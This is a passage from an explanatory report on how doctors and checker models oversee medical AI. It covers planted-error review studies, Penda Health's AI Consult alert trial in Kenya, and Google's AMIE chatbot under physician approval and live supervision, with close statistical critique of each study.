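So knowing the source made no detectable difference. The comparison is loose, because the questions changed between the stages and the doctors ran the conversations themselves only in the first. With 75 ratings of AI answers in each stage, the study could also have missed a difference of a quarter of a point or more. The result fits an older experiment by Gaube and colleagues, also cited in *Source-Dependent Deference*, in which humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly under either label. Telling reviewers that a machine wrote the text may therefore do little to make them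 check it more carefully.

The doctors also overlooked false references. They were no less satisfied with o1 than with OpenEvidence, even though 65% of the references in o1's answers did not exist and OpenEvidence invented none. Looking up a reference takes only a minute or so, but nobody had asked the doctors to check them. Ben Shitrit and colleagues did not measure whether the medical advice was correct, so doctors who rated an answer with false references highly may still have been right about its advice.

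### When the reviewer lowers accuracy

Doctors can also make a good tool's results worse by overruling its correct answers. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone. It attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that the program is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and it is strongest in highly trained experts.

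Trials with language models have had similar results. *AI Consilium* summarises one by Goh and colleagues in which doctors who used GPT-4 managed patients better than doctors without it, but took longer and did not clearly do better than GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who consulted an AI before or after forming their own opinion did better than doctors with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

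In the dermatology study, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the doctors who used it were right in 82.6%. Counted as a review of CORA's answers, the doctors' decisions fixed 31 errors and introduced 67. In 61 of those 67, the doctors kept a wrong answer when CORA had the right one, and in the other 6 they abandoned a right answer that CORA agreed with.

Let a be the model's accuracy, g the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer puts right, and s the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Review raises accuracy only if

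(1 − a) × g > a × s

In this study, doctors fixed 31 of 92 wrong answers (g = 0.337) and spoiled 67 of 644 right ones (s = 0.104). At those rates, their review would have left accuracy unchanged for a model that was right about 76% of the time (a = 0.76). It would have raised the accuracy of a model below that level and lowered the accuracy of one above it. To break even with a model that is right 98% of the time, a reviewer would have to be 49 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

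The figures would change in practice. The doctors had committed to their own answers first, which probably made them less willing to change their minds than someone who approves drafts, and they might trust a model more after seeing it succeed. Biro's doctors had the opposite problem and left too much unchanged. Columbia's finding about order suggests that a way of working that reduces one of these faults may well increase the other.

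The largest reported gap in diagnostic accuracy between a system and doctors comes from *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026). It presents a study, published in *Science*, in which Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors scored 47%.

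If a doctor replaced the system's diagnosis with their own every time they disagreed, that 83% would fall to 36%. This is a strong reason not to let a generalist overrule such a system on a rare disease merely because its answer looks odd.

However, the study compared the system with doctors who worked without it, so it didn't measure what happens when doctors review the system's output. A reviewer can also catch an error without solving the case. For example, a doctor who would never have thought of the diagnosis can still notice that the patient is allergic to the proposed drug. A generalist faced with one of these cases would usually refer the patient to a specialist. Simulations also supply findings on request, whereas at a bedside someone has to examine the patient and may get the finding wrong.

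Another weakness of the argument from accuracy is that it counts every error equally. The dermatologists introduced 67 errors and fixed 31, so their review would still have been worthwhile if the average error they fixed was more than 2.2 times as harmful as the average one they introduced. The study did not grade harm, so we don't know whether it was. In triage, reviewers could be free to make the advice more urgent but need a colleague's agreement to make it less urgent. That would prevent the most dangerous kind of bad correction but cause some over-triage. None of these studies tested such a rule.

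### A second model that reads the draft

Because doctors miss so many errors, several groups have built models that check a draft and flag problems for the doctor. Chen and colleagues gave their checker the patient's message, the draft and data from the medical record. An improved version also received up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies. On 100 messages labelled by one doctor, the plain version found 29% of the errors and the improved version found 58%, counting an error as found only if the checker identified its exact type. But only 44% of the improved version's flags matched the doctor's labels.

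Many of the mismatches were about style, because the checker too readily flagged clear instructions as ambiguous. It also missed breaches of local working practice, some of which staff have never written down. Using one doctor as the standard is another limitation, because doctors miss many errors, although this one was looking for them with a list of 59 types.

Omissions are harder to detect. Fox and colleagues studied checkers for AI scribes, the programs that listen to a consultation and write the medical note. Two of the three commercial scribes they audited had written up a physical examination after a telephone call. To test the checkers, they made flawed copies of accurate notes, each with one fact removed, added or altered, and had eight versions of a checking model score both notes in each pair against the transcript. The checkers scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time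 when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing, where chance would give 50%. A model from another company showed the same weakness.

Rewording the instructions and running the checker eight times barely helped. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. The better of two versions caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones, for about five cents a note. If 100 of every 1,000 notes had an omission, it would catch 37 of them, miss 63, and wrongly flag 56 complete notes. The lead author works for Composo, which uses such a checker in its own evaluations, but the results don't make the checker look good.

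The method requires listing facts from a transcript, and a reply to a patient has no equivalent source. The checker could list what the patient wrote, but the most dangerous omission in a triage message is often something nobody mentioned, such as a question about pregnancy or a warning to call an ambulance if the pain spreads. A fixed list of warnings for each complaint might work instead.

A flag helps only if the doctor acts on it. Suppose doctors catch a third of bad drafts unaided, and a checker flags 37% of the ones they would have missed. If they act on every flag, they stop about 58 of every 100 bad drafts. If they act on half, they stop about 46, so more than half of the bad drafts could still go out despite both checks. This is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different tasks.

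*CARE* (2026) describes a tool that marks possible omissions and false statements in summaries of medical documents. Three clinicians reviewed some documents with the marks and some without, and all three found more of the real omissions themselves when they had the marks. The marks covered 56.7% of the omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3% on their own. The combined 79% overstates what the clinicians noticed, because it includes omissions that the tool marked and the clinician ignored. Even with the marks, they removed or rewrote only 56% of the false sentences. Three people doing a benchmark task are too few to support firm conclusions. Live care, where clinicians in Kenya have worked with AI alerts, is a harder test.

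Telling doctors to think harder has a poor record. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which cognitive forcing, the use of techniques that make people stop and question their first diagnosis, did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

All the reviewers in these experiments practise human medicine, so the results may not carry over to vets. A veterinary company could measure how often its own vets catch errors with little effort. Vet-AI, for example, could add a few dozen invented chats with known errors to its weekly reviews and count how many of the errors its vets report.

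## Clinicians using AI alerts in Kenyan primary care

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor present. In Penda's AI Consult tool, a language model checks the clinical officer's notes during the visit and raises an alert about possible errors. The clinical officer decides first and then judges the alert with the patient in the room, whereas the doctors in the planted-error experiments mostly reviewed a machine's work.

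Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the tool in a randomized trial at 16 clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The results were inconclusive on whether patients did better. The trial also included an audit of 1,000 alerts, which is the best evidence so far on how clinicians handle a model's advice in live care.

### From a button to a pop-up

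The first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024, ran only when the clinician clicked a button. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, but that clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar. Relying on clinicians to request a safety check is a poor design, because a clinician who is confident but wrong is likely to skip it.

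The second version, which the trial tested, runs by itself. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field (the complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the patient's identifiers. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the three possible results:

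- Green: no concerns. A tick appears.
- Yellow: a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open it.
- Red: a safety-critical concern. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

Acknowledging a red alert doesn't mean acting on it. The clinician can close the pop-up and carry on with the original plan.

Penda first tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also showed red alerts too often when details were missing from the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that rule to keep clinicians from ignoring the pop-ups. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert.

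Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case where the tool helped. A clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert pointed to his fast heart rate and suggested checking his heart. This prompted Njeri to listen with a stethoscope and hear a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. The model couldn't have made that diagnosis from the notes, because nobody had listened to the boy's heart before the alert.

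### A higher failure rate and a ratio below one

The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and analysed 9,347 patient visits between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and doctors who didn't know which group a patient was in judged each reported event.

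Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), so the unadjusted odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

A raw rate and an adjusted ratio can point in opposite directions if the two groups saw their patients in different places. Suppose there are only two clinics. Clinic B treats sicker patients, and the tool cuts failures by a fifth in both clinics (all numbers are invented):

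| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 8 of 800 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 200 (4.0%) | 16 of 500 (3.2%) |
| Both | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

The tool helps in each clinic but looks harmful overall, because half of the patients seen with it come from Clinic B, compared with a fifth of those seen without it. An adjusted analysis, which compares patients within each clinic, gives an odds ratio of about 0.8.

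The real trial had imbalances of this kind because it randomized clinicians, not patients. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool and 9% of those seen without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment failed more often at Zimmerman than at Pipeline, for whatever reason, the raw failure rate among patients seen with the tool would rise. A very busy clinician with a bad record affects the adjusted result less than the raw one, because the statistical model accounts for the tendency of one clinician's patients to have similar outcomes.

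Adjusting is the right way to analyse such a trial. But a change from 1.08 to 0.77 is large, and Agweyu and colleagues don't report the number of failures in each clinic, so readers can't tell where the change comes from. They do report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all the clinics.

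### Why the result is inconclusive

The confidence interval includes a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure and an 8% increase. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers conclude that a large benefit is unlikely, but treatment fails for only about 20 in 1,000 patients without the tool, so 13 fewer failures would be a large benefit.

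Summaries of the trial have leaned both for and against the tool. Michigan Public's story, from NPR, reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but doesn't mention that there were more failures with the tool. The paper's abstract states that the tool "did not reduce treatment failure". That is also too strong, because the interval includes a substantial reduction.

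The trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect, because its planners chose a sample size to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The team considered extending the trial but decided not to.

The tool may also do some good that the trial couldn't measure. If Njeri had sent the baby home, his cold would probably have cleared up within 14 days and the visit would have counted as a success. The trial also began enrolling patients four days after an earlier study of the tool ended in the same network. Some clinicians in the trial's control group may have learned from the alerts in that study, which would make the two groups more alike.

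Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to show much about the tool's safety. They affected 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it, and the reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have nearly doubled the odds of serious harm or cut them by more than two thirds.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

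A panel of six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the model's advice, noted whether the clinician had followed it, and judged whether the clinician's decision was justified. A flow diagram from Agweyu and colleagues gives the counts:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
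| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

The panel considered 42 pieces of advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians rejected 17 of these (40%), partly followed 16 and fully followed 9. With so few cases, the true rejection rate could be from about 27% to 55%, which includes the one third of errors that doctors caught in the planted-error experiments. Clinicians who partly followed the advice may have followed only the harmless part in some cases, but the diagram doesn't show this.

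Clinicians rejected 206 (22%) of the 918 pieces of advice that the panel considered sound. They were more likely to reject unsafe advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But because unsafe advice was so rare, they rejected 12 pieces of sound advice for every unsafe one. They fully followed 21% of the unsafe advice and 20% of the sound advice, so they were no better than chance at choosing which advice to accept in full.

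The panel judged the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. The clinician had followed the advice only partly in 487 of these, not at all in 214, and fully in 15, so in 98% of the unjustified decisions the clinician did not fully follow the advice. A clinic that counted only cases in which staff acted on unsafe advice would find 25 and miss the 206 in which a clinician dismissed a sound warning about a possibly serious error.

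### Were the refusals really mistakes?

The panel judged only 18 of the 232 refusals justified. That may be too harsh, because the panel worked from the records, and a clinician may have known but not recorded that the patient couldn't pay for a test or had already declined it.

Clinicians in the same clinics have given sensible reasons for distrusting the tool. Some told Obong'o and colleagues that its first version recommended medicines not sold in Kenya or tests their clinics don't usually do, and that it mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. In a survey by Korom and colleagues, a clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything.

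The panel may also have been subject to automation bias, because its members read the refused advice, most of which looked good, before assessing each refusal. Korom and colleagues had other doctors rate visits without telling them that the tool existed. Those doctors found a treatment error in 68% of visits whose last treatment alert was red, and a diagnosis error in 46% of visits whose last diagnosis alert was red. In some of these visits, the tool ran silently and the clinician never saw an alert, so the percentages don't measure refusals directly. Still, they suggest that an unresolved red alert often, but not always, reflects a real error.

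An audit of red alerts can't detect errors that the tool marks with a green tick. In the same data, the doctors found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the final result for treatment was green, and a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where the final result for diagnosis was green. For the choice of tests, the colour was useless, as the error rate was 31% after green and 29% after red. A clinician who relies on the tick as a second opinion would often be falsely reassured, which is the error of omission described in the first section. However, the doctors agreed only modestly about what counted as an error, so some of these may be differences of opinion.

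### An earlier audit with the opposite pattern

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had already audited the first, button-operated version. Doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of those 115 visits (58%), the clinician's final notes at least partly reflected the harmful recommendations. In 362 other visits, the clinician kept a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

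The researchers calculated that clinicians had acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice, and concluded that they were much more likely to follow harmful advice. But the rates for harmful and beneficial advice aren't comparable. When the researchers reviewed the cases with major safety concerns again, they found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can follow that kind of advice by doing nothing, but usually has to change the plan to follow helpful advice.

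Red alerts allow a fairer comparison because each one flags a possible problem in the record. In the trial's audit, clinicians at least partly followed 60% of the unsafe advice and 78% of the sound advice. The first audit's finding therefore seems to reflect clinicians' tendency to leave their plans alone. They often leave a mistake in place even when the model flags it, and are more likely to do so when the model's output supports the mistake.

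### Coaching clinicians to act on alerts

Penda and OpenAI studied the second version before the trial. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. It ran the tool silently for the other half, so Korom and colleagues could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The study covered about 40,000 visits, and 108 doctors rated the notes from a random 5,666 of them.

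From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking a history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The published figures imply that the doctors found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool, compared with 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%.

The gains in diagnosis and treatment were small at first. During February, clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. The rate started at 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts resolved hardly more of them than clinicians who couldn't.

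Penda then had respected colleagues in each clinic promote the tool, coached clinicians individually, and told each one how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. These efforts may not explain the whole drop, because Penda had also fixed slow responses and unreliable pop-ups. Towards the end, the rate rose again among the clinicians with the highest rates, and the researchers suspect that they had disengaged from the tool.

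The share of visits in which the first check came back red also fell over time, from 45% to 35%, among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. Clinicians may have learned to provide better care or to write notes that avoid alerts. There is weak evidence for the second explanation, because GPT-4.1 found a 22% reduction in treatment errors when it rated the visits, compared with 13% when doctors rated them. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that notes written under a language model's supervision may receive better ratings from another language model.

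Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts also carries the risk that they will improve their position by following every red alert, including the unsafe ones. By the trial's figures, about 4% of red alerts contain unsafe advice. Following every alert would probably still be safer than ignoring a fifth of the sound ones, as clinicians do now, unless the average unsafe recommendation is many times as harmful as the average missed warning. Neither study measured this difference in harm. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its result is weak evidence of how patients would fare if Penda pushed clinicians harder to follow the alerts.

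Acting on alerts took time. In the earlier study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, but in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

### Two deaths

Staff at Penda filed 12 patient safety reports during the earlier study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had the tool. In three of the seven, the alerts would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them. One of these patients was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died. The tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This was early in the rollout, when the pop-ups didn't always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts.

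The other patient who died was in the group without the tool. This young adult came in with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and the silent version raised several red alerts that no one could see. Korom and colleagues judged that both deaths might have been preventable. In three other reports, the tool was available but missed the problem, which in one case was a medicine that was unsafe in the first trimester of pregnancy. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice created a new danger.

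Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool and 4.3% of those seen without it said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who the doctors thought had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had come for a prescription and got one.

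### Better notes or better care

The strongest results for the tool come from doctors' ratings of clinicians' notes. In the trial, the expert panel rated 2,000 records, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for both diagnosis and treatment plan. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes this as better decision-making. But the software let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the notes could have improved more than the care did.

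The trial's more specific measures give some reason for doubt. Clinicians with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics for patients with a fever, giving malaria drugs only after a positive test, or diagnosing high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this doubt at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without being told which was which. For 59 of the patients, academic doctors also compared the plans from the written records.

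The academic doctors found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision. The doctors who had examined the same 59 patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be chance. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right about long-term risks, particularly from high blood pressure. But like the doctors who rated the Kenyan notes, they could judge only what was written down.

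The Nigerian health workers were also poor at choosing which advice to follow. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and following one was about as likely to move the tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's plan as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. Yet they reported that the model had improved care in 95% of visits and had made an error in 0.5%. They had to write an explanation to report an error, which may have discouraged them from doing so.

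### Who built and paid for the tool

Penda designed AI Consult with EasyClinic, its medical records software supplier, and pays OpenAI for access to the model. OpenAI funded the earlier study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the doctors who rated the notes. Several researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. The raters didn't know about the tool, which limits how far these interests could have biased their ratings.

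The trial was more independent than the earlier study. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. However, two of the trial's researchers, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, led the earlier study and hold stock options in Penda.

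## Google's AMIE under physician supervision

Google has tested its diagnostic chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) under two arrangements stricter than Penda's, where clinicians could close a red alert and carry on. In one, a doctor had to approve any diagnosis or plan before the patient received it. In the other, a doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it.

### Approval before advice

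Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the first arrangement in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Their "guardrailed" version of AMIE interviews the patient by text. It takes a history, asks further questions to distinguish between possible diagnoses, then summarises the information it has gathered and invites corrections. It isn't supposed to give the patient a diagnosis. A second component checks each reply for individual medical advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. If it finds any, it tries up to three times to rewrite the reply.

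A third component writes a note for the doctor, covering what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The doctor sees both beside the full transcript, can edit them, and then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

Taken literally, the ban on individual advice also stops the chatbot from telling someone to go to the emergency room now. Someone describing a heart attack can't wait until a doctor opens the note, so a clinic using this design would need an exception for emergencies. The chatbot would then handle the most dangerous part of triage before anyone checked its advice.

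The test used 60 invented cases. Actors played each one three times, once with AMIE, once with a primary care doctor who had only a few years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a doctor's supervision). Like AMIE, the human clinicians had to interview by text, withhold advice and write a note. Twenty doctors with more experience reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and other doctors rated the results.

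| | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

AMIE broke its rule in six of the 60 consultations. Each time, the patient read advice that no doctor had seen, so r in the first section's formula was slightly below 1. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the test probably underestimates the human clinicians, who don't normally work this way. The doctors broke the rule most often, possibly because they are used to telling patients what may be wrong and find it hard to stop.

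AMIE also asked about only 64.2% of the warning signs that the examiners considered important for each case. The human groups did worse, at 40.0% and 51.7%. A doctor who reads the transcript hours later can notice that AMIE never asked about a stiff neck, for example, but has to contact the patient to find out whether they have one.

### What the reviewing doctors changed

The reviewing doctors approved 56 of AMIE's 60 messages, some after editing. Independent raters thought the doctors had made the right decision in only half the cases. They usually complained that the doctors hadn't edited the note properly.

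The edits improved the list of diagnoses in four of AMIE's 60 cases, made it worse in 13 and did neither in 43. The results for the management plans were similar but less pronounced. The reviewers thought that, on average, 40% of a note's sections needed changes likely to matter clinically.

The same reviewers helped the human groups more, improving the diagnoses in 12 of the early-career doctors' cases and 10 of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases. This fits the break-even rule, described in the section on planted errors, that review helps a weak draft more than a strong one.

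Some of the drop in AMIE's diagnosis ratings after review may be due to shorter notes. Reviewers often shortened AMIE's wordy notes, for example by removing its reasons for the diagnoses, which could lower the rating without putting anyone in danger. Reviewers also commonly added instructions to escalate. In one real example from the test, AMIE's note didn't mention that the patient might need to go into hospital. Correcting that omission may prevent serious harm, but the diagnosis rating doesn't measure this benefit. The results therefore suggest that doctors should be slow to change AMIE's diagnoses, but they don't show that patients would be safer without the review.

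### A doctor watching every chat

For the second arrangement, Google worked with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report that 100 patients completed a chat with AMIE between April and November 2025, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The analysis covers the 98 who also attended the appointment. *The Lancet* has since published the study, as Schaekermann (2026) announced for Google in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

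This version did tell patients what might be wrong, presenting the possibilities as topics to discuss with their doctor. One of seven internal medicine doctors watched each chat through a shared screen on a video call, with their own camera off. The supervisor had to stop the chat for any of four reasons:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress caused by the conversation
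- potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgment
- a request from the patient to stop.

After the chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. Live supervision has a better chance of a successful correction (c) than Vet-AI's weekly review, because the patient hears the correction within minutes, before acting on the advice.

No supervisor stopped a chat. Brodeur and colleagues, in the version they released in March, count three times when a supervisor spoke to the patient about the chat's content. One supervisor asked about symptoms to check for a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained which changes should send the patient to emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation had yet to happen. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which came out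 after the study appeared in *The Lancet*, reports that doctors corrected or added to as many as six chats. The *Lancet* version may count these events differently.

Even three remarks are more informative than the zero. Two of them concerned emergencies, where a triage tool can do the most damage. Three in 100 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

### What no stops in 98 chats can show

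A study that records no events can still set an upper limit on how common they are. If the true chance of a stop is p, the chance of seeing none in 98 independent chats is (1 − p)⁹⁸. The upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)⁹⁸ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3 divided by the number of chats, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Here it gives 3/98, or about 3.1% (3.0% using all 100 completed chats). If one chat in 100 needed stopping, there would still be a 37% chance of no stops in a study of this size.

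A limit of 3% is not very reassuring, because 3% of the clinic's 1,452 urgent care visits during the study would be about 44 visits. Google would need around 3,000 chats in a row without a stop to bring the limit down to one in 1,000.

After 50 chats, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. Each model therefore ran only about 50 chats, so the limit for either one alone is higher still, at about 6%.

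The 3% limit also applies only to stopped chats, and a supervisor stops a chat only after noticing a problem. If supervisors noticed one harmful answer in three, roughly the rate at which doctors fixed bad drafts in the planted-error experiments, harmful answers could occur in up to 9% of chats. These supervisors probably noticed more than a third because watching was their only task, but nobody planted errors to measure how many they caught.

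The patients were also at lower risk than people who would use such a tool at home. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded patients with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint. Everyone had an appointment within days, where a clinician could correct any false reassurance. Brodeur and colleagues say that AMIE's ability to direct real patients to emergency care remains unstudied. The study therefore can't measure how often AMIE under-triages emergencies, the main concern with ChatGPT Health.

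Even this screening let through two patients with excluded problems, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health, which they mentioned only during the chat. The recorded reason for each visit was not what the patient really wanted to discuss, so a clinic that relied on booking notes to keep unsuitable patients away from a chatbot would miss such cases.

Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions that doctors monitored the chats, but its headline leaves this out. The study tested AMIE with a doctor watching, so it is much weaker evidence about AMIE used alone. The patients also knew a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues think this may have changed how the patients behaved, for example by making them less likely to challenge AMIE with something they had read online.

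### AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians' diagnoses

Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis first for 55 of the 98 patients (56%), in its top three for 73 and in its top seven for 88 (90%).

These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. The clinicians received AMIE's list before the appointment, and for 52 patients no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE's suggestions could have influenced the diagnoses used to judge it. AMIE was somewhat more accurate for these patients than for the 46 with a confirming test, but their illnesses may have been easier to diagnose, since many minor complaints pass before anyone orders a test.

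Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', in a uniform format that concealed the source. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient and reading the medical record and AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. On the other hand, the researchers cut the longer list of diagnoses in each pair, usually AMIE's, to the length of the shorter one.

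The blinding only partly worked, although Brodeur and colleagues describe it as robust. The raters made a guess about the source in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, well above chance. A rater who recognised AMIE's style might have marked it up or down for that reason.

The study had no comparison group of patients who saw a clinician without chatting to AMIE first, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care. It took place at a single clinic, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded it. Many of the researchers work for Google, and the hospital doctors who rated the chats also co-wrote the paper. Some of these doctors had supervised chats, though none rated a chat they had watched. However, the researchers registered the study and set its stopping rules before it began, which makes it harder to choose a flattering result afterwards.

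### The cost in doctors' time

Reviewing AMIE's note took about 60% of the time that doctors had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. That overstates the saving slightly, because reviewers sent four of the 60 patients (6.7%) for a follow-up consultation. If each of those takes as long as a full text consultation, the average cost per patient is

0.60 + 0.067 × 1 ≈ 0.67

of a consultation, and a doctor could handle about three patients in the time that two would otherwise take. This is a real gain but not a dramatic one, and it may shrink in an ordinary clinic. Doctors usually talk faster than they type, so a text consultation is a slow standard to beat. The two times also come from separate studies.

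Live supervision takes more staff time. The supervisor has to be there for the whole chat and the conversation afterwards, and in Boston many patients also needed help to log in and share their screen. The patient then saw another clinician as planned. In a hypothetical case where a 20-minute chat shortens the later visit by five minutes, the clinic would use 20 minutes of one doctor's time to save five minutes of another's. To break even, one supervisor would have to watch four chats at once, which would make automation complacency more likely.

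The supervision also limited who could take part, because patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screen. This probably made the group younger. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits, but only 39% of the participants said they were 50 or older.

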